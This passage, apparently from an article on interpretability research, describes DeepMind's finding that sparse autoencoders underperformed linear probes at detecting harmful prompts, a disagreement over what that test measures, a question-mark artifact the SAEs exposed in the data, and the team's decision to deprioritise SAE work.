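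The wider conclusion is also disputed. In the discussion of the results, Samuel Marks, who co-wrote SAEBench, argued that even a perfect SAE might not beat a linear probe on this test. In his view, the test measures whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which might not be true however good the SAE is. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but that one this large suggested the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

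The SAEs did help check the data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too.

After these results, the team made SAE research a lower priority, though it still released Gemma Scope 2 for others to use. Smith and colleagues recommended that researchers spend much less effort on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, which was the main thing JumpReLU had improved.
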